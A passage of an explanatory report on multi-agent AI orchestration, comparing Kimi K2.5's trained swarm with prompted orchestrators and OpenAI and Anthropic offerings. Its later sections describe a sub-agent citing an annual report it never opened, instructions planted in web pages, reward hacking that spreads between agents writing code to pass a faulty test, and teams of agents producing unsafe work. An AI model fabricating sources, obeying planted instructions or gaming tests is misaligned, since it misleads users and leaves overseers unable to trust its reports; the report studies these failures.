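|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve very hard competition problems | 57.1 | 83.0 | 8th |
| Batch Download | Find and save the right files among near-duplicates | 36.5 | 87.8 | 8th |
| Multi-Text Understanding | Answer questions about more than 24 documents | 22.5 | 48.8 | 9th |
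| Multi-Perspective Analysis | Review a research paper from several angles | 76.5 | 77.2 | Joint 6th |
| Root Cause Analysis | Trace a software failure through its records | 8.8 | 10.0 | 2nd |
| Treasure Hunt | Direct scouts and carriers across a hidden map | 8.3 | 10.3 | 2nd |
| Long-Text Generation | Write a survey article from several papers | 40.7 | 48.2 | 5th |
| Wide Search | Fill in a table from the web | 12.1 | 38.7 | 9th |

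The average scores for all ten orchestrators were:

| Orchestrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 |

Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator on wide searches, long documents and large downloads, so it is surprising that K2.5 came eighth or ninth on the three tasks that match this training. It came second on two other tasks, but nearly every model failed those. In Treasure Hunt, even GPT-5.4 brought back only about a tenth of the treasure's value.

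One explanation is that K2.5 learned to delegate to sub-agents much like itself, using Moonshot's two tools, and that this skill transfers poorly to unfamiliar software and small models from other companies. Another is that GPT-5.4 and some of the others are stronger models. SwarmBench can't separate these explanations, since it doesn't include a version of K2.5 without PARL. It also can't show whether K2.5 has learned when to work alone, because every orchestrator in SwarmBench has to delegate.

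The scores call for some caution because a single run on 50 MATH problems, each marked right or wrong, can't produce 57.1% or 83.0%. Those figures match 28 out of 49 and 39 out of 47, which suggests the researchers left out a few problems for some models.

Gao and colleagues had a model score how well each run divided, delegated and merged work. They told it to look for faults such as vague plans, overlapping roles and trusting one sub-agent despite conflicting reports, but they published only its scores and didn't count how often each fault occurred. Merging scored lowest overall, and maths problems were the hardest to divide. The three scores had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with a human's, so they are better for comparing groups of runs than for judging a single one.

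Another experiment also supports prompted delegation. The researchers gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same amount of money to spend as a swarm led by the same model. On long-text generation, the larger budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also did better on multi-document questions and wide search, though not on tracing software failures. Its advantage therefore didn't come only from higher spending, but some of it may have come from the five other models that the orchestrator could use as sub-agents.

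### Improving an orchestrator through its prompt

An orchestrator can also learn from experience without any change to its weights. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that runs tasks, records the results and costs, and uses them to rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. The paper also describes training the orchestrator on examples of expert delegation.

Gao and colleagues took the second route with a method called SwarmExp. A language model reads records of earlier runs and extracts general workflows, short pieces of advice and notes on what each sub-agent model does well. The software then adds this material to the orchestrator's context. They tested it with GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator and compared it with AOrchestra, which runs its sub-agents one after another:

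| Task | AOrchestra | Swarm | Swarm with SwarmExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Text Understanding | 36.0 | 48.8 | **49.1** |
| Root Cause Analysis | 10.7 | 10.0 | **16.4** |
| Long-Text Generation | 43.6 | 48.2 | **54.7** |
| Wide Search | 38.6 | 38.7 | **41.6** |

The notes helped on every task, and GPT-5.4's notes also helped other orchestrators in 14 of 16 tests. The notes about sub-agent models mattered most. K2.5's orchestrator would benefit less from these, since its sub-agents all run on the same model. On wide search, running sub-agents in sequence was as accurate as running them in parallel, which fits the view that parallel work mainly saves time.

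These gains may be overstated, because Gao and colleagues drew the notes from runs on SwarmBench and don't describe a separate set of test questions. The notes were also less useful on other tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator, notes from multi-document questions lowered the wide-search score from 19.1 to 11.4. A written rule that suits one kind of task can therefore hurt performance on another, which is an argument for training on a broad mix of tasks.

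### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer in late 2026

When Zhang surveyed the field in May, the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code didn't disclose whether either company trained its models to coordinate agents. In July, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with an "ultra" mode that can delegate work to other models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) states that the company trained the model "end-to-end" with multi-agent orchestration, among other features, but doesn't describe the reward or the tasks, or explain whether the sub-agents also learned. Moonshot is therefore no longer the only large developer that says it trains models for delegation, though it has explained its methods in far more detail.

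Ultra mode's measured gain is modest. Arcade, a software company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when working alone and 91.9% in ultra mode. That is about 28% fewer failures, but the comparison doesn't hold computing power constant.

Instructions still matter for a trained orchestrator. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has a good sense of how many sub-agents to create, but also calls its delegation "very steerable". OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide includes one sample instruction that forbids sub-agents unless the user asks for them and another that encourages their use. The guide recommends running at most three sub-agents at once for most jobs, far fewer than Moonshot's 300. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in early tests the later GPT-6 Astra could direct and evaluate sub-agents, including ones running other models.

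Anthropic has added a way for Claude to plan a swarm by writing a script that specifies which agents start, in what order, and what happens to their answers (Vonk, 2026, *Dynamic workflows*). Separate software then runs the script. The results stay in the script's variables, so they don't fill the orchestrator's context. This resembles the Python program in Moonshot's origin story, except that the model writes it. Because the script determines what runs next, it may badly handle situations Claude didn't plan for.

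In October, Anthropic brought these workflows to its hosted agents, with up to 1,000 agents in a run. For a demonstration, it hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026) reports that a single agent found 14 to 27 bugs per run, while the workflow consistently found 66. Repeated single-agent runs might find about as many. If a single agent had an independent 30% chance of finding each bug in each run, eight runs together would find about 66. Real bugs vary in difficulty, so matching the workflow would probably take more than eight runs.

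The same month, Anthropic advised many business customers to use fewer sub-agents. *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often gave better results than a set of specialised sub-agents, and was usually faster and cheaper. Some companies had created a sub-agent for each department. One company had about a dozen sub-agents, which made it hard to give customers a consistent experience.

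Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when tasks can run in parallel, when a context gets too full, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It criticizes divisions of work that developers fixed in advance, so its criticism doesn't apply to an orchestrator that decides how to divide each request. But the criticism does suggest that a single agent will be able to handle more of the work as models improve.

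### Orchestrators that don't wait for the slowest sub-agent

In Moonshot's published design, one slow sub-agent holds up the whole group. An asynchronous orchestrator can act on each report as it arrives.

In OpenAI's multi-agent service, GPT-5.6 can create a sub-agent, send it a message, give it more work, interrupt it, list all the agents or wait for an update. An orchestrator that had received 39 of 40 company reports could start comparing them while the last sub-agent was still searching. If it noticed that some sub-agents had used a different definition of revenue, it could correct them during that time. The user would still have to wait for the fortieth report, unless the orchestrator divided the research on that company or gave up on it.

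The software around the model can reintroduce waiting. If a sub-agent needs a tool that runs on the customer's own computers, an ordinary web request returns nothing until every active agent has finished or paused for a tool. OpenAI therefore recommends a persistent connection, which delivers each result as soon as it is ready.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a system in which agents can read each other's unfinished work. A language model stores an internal record of the text it has processed. In AsyncLLM, each agent writes to its own block of this record and can read other agents' blocks directly. Two sub-agents working on a maths problem can therefore follow each other's progress without sending messages.

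The difficulty is to combine the blocks without processing all their text again. For ordinary attention layers, the software leaves the stored text in place and adjusts the position of only the new token that looks back at it. Some layers instead compress everything so far into a memory state $S$ of fixed size. For these, the software saves a block's effect as two matrices, $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$, and applies them to whatever came before:

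$$S_{\text{after}}=S_{\text{before}}\,\hat{A}+\hat{B}$$

AsyncLLM needs no extra training, which is evidence that capable models can adapt to new forms of parallel work when the software supports such work. Yakushev and colleagues tested AsyncLLM with Qwen models on live video, video games and system monitoring, but not on the long web searches for which Moonshot promotes its swarm. The models could also design their own arrangements of parallel processes, but not yet reliably.

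### Hands-on tests

In a trial by Leiphone, Kimi K2.6 organised a team of agents to build a browser version of macOS. Before writing any code, it chose the technical tools, file structure and standards for checking the work. One agent then built the foundations, another the desktop and windows, and a third the applications. Three reviewers reported problems, which K2.6 ranked by priority. It then made a second round of changes, which included animating the windows and replacing emoji with proper icons.

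Because the prompt asked for several agents, the trial shows that K2.6 can delegate when told to, but not that it would have chosen to. Leiphone also argues that a single agent would almost certainly have overflowed its context. The review stage doesn't support this, since the three reviewers used about 92,000 tokens in total, little more than a third of K2.6's context window. Leiphone gives no token counts for the development stages, which may have needed more.

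*Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* (Labonne, 2026) collects user reports from K2.5's first two weeks. Users found the swarm effective for parallel web research and for gathering data on many niches, but had trouble editing its output. In one spreadsheet task, every sub-agent defined the columns slightly differently.

Vague assignments would cause this problem, and it occurred with a trained orchestrator, so PARL evidently hadn't trained the orchestrator to write clear assignments reliably. However, Labonne's reports are anecdotes and don't show how often the problem occurred or whether a prompted orchestrator would have done better.

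### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone with suitable hardware can run K2.5 as an orchestrator, because Moonshot has published the weights, the system prompt, the two delegation tools and the step limits. Doubleword, another company, has written an open-source version of the surrounding software. Results will still vary with the search engine, the web pages available that day and the browser tools.

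Running a large swarm at home would be slow. Labonne reports that a heavily compressed version of K2.5 takes up about 240 gigabytes and produces around ten tokens per second on a computer with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and plenty of RAM. At that speed, 100 sub-agents writing 5,000 tokens each, one after another, would take almost 14 hours. Most researchers would have to rent larger machines or pay a company that hosts the model.

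Outsiders can't repeat the PARL training or test what it added. Moonshot hasn't released the training tasks, the reward settings, the checkpoints it used as frozen sub-agents, or a version of K2.5 from just before PARL. K2 Thinking, the previous public model, is a poor substitute for that version because it also lacks K2.5's other training.

Researchers could already run a narrower test by putting K2.5 and other open-weight models in charge of identical K2.5 sub-agents, with Moonshot's own tools and a fixed token budget. The test should include tasks that a single agent does better, and the orchestrators should be free not to delegate. This would show whether K2.5 delegates more sensibly than the other models under the conditions it was trained for, although it couldn't prove that PARL was the reason.

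## Errors and misconduct that spread between agents

Because the orchestrator receives only each sub-agent's final message, it may not detect when a sub-agent invents a source, skips a check or follows an instruction planted in a web page. It can then copy the error into the answer or into the tasks it assigns to the next group of sub-agents.

### One false figure

Suppose a user wants the 2025 revenue of 40 private companies, with profiles of the ten largest. For one company, a sub-agent finds no official figure, only a blogger's guess of $80 million. It returns "$80 million, annual report", although it never opened one.

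The orchestrator has 40 short messages in the same format, so this one doesn't stand out. It enters the figure in the table and ranks the company eighth. It then launches ten sub-agents to write the profiles and tells one of them that the company's revenue is $80 million. That sub-agent has no reason to doubt its assignment, so it repeats the figure. The finished report gives the figure in the table, the profile and the summary, and a reader could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

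*From Spark to Fire* (2026) attributes this kind of spread to context reuse, in which later agents adopt a false claim because it is in the text they work from. K2.5's sub-agents don't read each other's messages, so a false claim has to pass through the orchestrator, which can then spread it to every sub-agent launched afterwards.

A fact-checking sub-agent might catch the error, depending on its assignment:

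| Assignment to the fact-checker | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Look for mistakes in this table" | The figure is plausible, so it stays |
| "Find this company's revenue" | The search may lead to the same blog and seem to confirm the figure |
| "Open the annual report and find the revenue" | The fact-checker discovers that the report doesn't exist or gives another figure |

Opening the cited source works best because it relies least on what the fact-checker already believes. Sub-agents can make this easier by returning a link and the sentence containing the figure, which use little of the orchestrator's context.

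A swarm's fact-checker is less useful if it relies on its own knowledge, because it is the same model as the researcher and may accept the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

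### Instructions planted in web pages

A web page can also contain text written to mislead an agent, such as an instruction to recommend a particular supplier. If a sub-agent obeys, the orchestrator receives a recommendation with no sign of where it came from. Separate contexts give some protection, because the planted text doesn't reach the orchestrator unless the sub-agent repeats it. But a wide swarm usually opens many more pages than a single agent, so it is more likely to encounter planted text.

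The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests whether agents follow planted instructions by placing them in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on that Chinese open-weight model. Automated attacks tailored to the model were harder to resist, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for less time than the American models did. The assessment doesn't cover Kimi, but the same method could test a swarm. Testers would need to count both how often a planted instruction misleads a sub-agent and how often it changes the final answer.

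### The groupthink claim

Moonshot AI claims that Agent Swarm "avoids groupthink structurally", because independent agents disagree and the system then has to reconcile their conclusions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can come to agree on something false. They can conform, changing their answers to match the others, or they can make the same mistake without any contact because they share a model. K2.5's separate contexts largely prevent conformity but not the errors that come from a shared model, so Moonshot's claim is, at best, true only of conformity.

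#### How often errors coincide

Li and Hai (2026) made the closest measurement in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, maths solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

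With errors this similar, adding voters helps little. If each agent is right with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. For agents that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these limits:

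| Agents | Correlation | Error rate with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0% |
| From different model families | 0.6 | 14% |
| Copies of one model, mean correlation | 0.84 | 18% |
| Copies of one model, median correlation | 1.00 | 20% |

At the mean correlation, even an unlimited number of copies would cut the error rate only from 20% to 18%.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives another way to see this, by converting $N$ agents with correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

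$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

On a set of hard exam questions, agents from the same model family had a correlation of about 0.88. At that level, both 30 agents and 100 agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents.

The same pattern appears when agents estimate quantities instead of voting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. Teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent estimates would have reduced it by at least 74%.

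#### Whether different models would help

Using different models would help somewhat, but their errors also overlap. In one of the datasets that Kim, Garg and colleagues examined, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

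Errors overlap partly because some questions are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of a model on the card game Hanabi. Case difficulty and model accuracy alone predicted that the copies would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent agents. Changing the model wouldn't remove this part of the overlap.

#### What carries over to a swarm

Li and Hai's models all saw the same evidence and couldn't search. Moonshot's sub-agents can run different searches and follow different instructions, so their errors may overlap less. But models that search can still make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three different models that used retrieved evidence to decide how events had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, often because the evidence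 was incomplete or misleading. Combining the models raised accuracy by about one point, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent.

Sub-agents also usually work on different parts of a task, so there are often no competing answers to vote on. A shared error then appears throughout the answer. If the model tends to confuse revenue with the value of signed contracts, all 40 research sub-agents may make that mistake, and the table will look consistent.

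Shared political bias is another risk. CAISI found that K2 Thinking, the model before K2.5, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. If K2.5 behaves similarly, the sceptical investor, the product manager and the ethicist in Moonshot's example could all have the same bias.

The orchestrator should therefore compare the evidence behind the sub-agents' answers instead of counting how many agree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a method that examines the agents' reasoning, so that a well-supported answer can be chosen even when most agents disagree with it. K2.5's orchestrator would need more than the final messages to do this. With a full log of each sub-agent's searches, pages and reasoning, a checker could see that nobody had opened the annual report.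 The log could stay in a file until the checker needed it.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing special code just to pass a test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

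Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which in most experiments showed whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
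| A cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore isn't enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it, because the record gives them working code and a sign that cheating is allowed. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the statement in their instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. An orchestrator could create a similar incentive by telling a sub-agent which checks its work must pass without making clear that the result must also be correct.

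Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agent cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

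It also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test Agent Swarm or any Kimi model.

K2.5's sub-agents are less exposed to this because they have no shared record of each other's work. A cheat could still spread if the orchestrator put one sub-agent's code into another's assignment. It could also spread through shared files or Claw Groups, in which agents share intermediate results. Starting with a fresh context seems to help. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, but 32% of the time when they started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

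### Safety problems that no agent owns

A team can also produce unsafe work when every agent does its own part as instructed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The coders couldn't message each other but shared a folder of files. This setup resembles Agent Swarm, but the study used only Claude models and didn't test Moonshot's system.

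In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the score shows which goal the agents favoured. With Claude Mythos Preview, the program written by a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the one written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

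More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the team did on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to solve. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The estimate relies on another model's labels of what happened in each run. That model had the outcome beforehand, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The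 same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. Averaged across the models, these changes increased the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team:

| Set-up | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 |
| Single agent | 24.1 |
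| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both the lead and the document | 31.8 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Naming one agent as lead worked much better than telling every coder to take personal responsibility, which didn't close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the instructions focused on safety. The lead and the document together were also the most reliable fix for the recommender.

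K2.5's orchestrator could create such a lead by writing the role into a sub-agent's system prompt. The lead would need access to the other sub-agents' files and would have to check their work after they finished. This check would add critical steps, so a tight limit on critical steps would make the orchestrator less likely to include it.

### Safety tests of Kimi models

The K2.5 technical report lists dozens of benchmarks for reasoning, coding, search and vision, but none tests the safety of the swarm. Moonshot AI reports that K2.5 scored 41.3% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws in software, but treats this as a measure of coding skill.

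*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of a later Kimi model by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The assessment describes tests of the model on its own and doesn't mention Agent Swarm.

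*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined a wider range of behaviour, including honesty and refusals. It compared K3 running on its developer's service, with reasoning and a content filter on, to K3 running on another company's servers, with both off. Neither set-up was a swarm. Because the set-ups differed in several ways, any difference in behaviour between them can't be traced to a single cause.

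Moonshot, the developer of K3.1 Pro, says it reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is not an independent result.

Tests of a single agent may not predict how a swarm handles a harmful request. A single agent sees the whole request and can refuse it, but a sub-agent sees only its own assignment, which may look harmless. The swarm's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the orchestrator recognises the problem before dividing the work.
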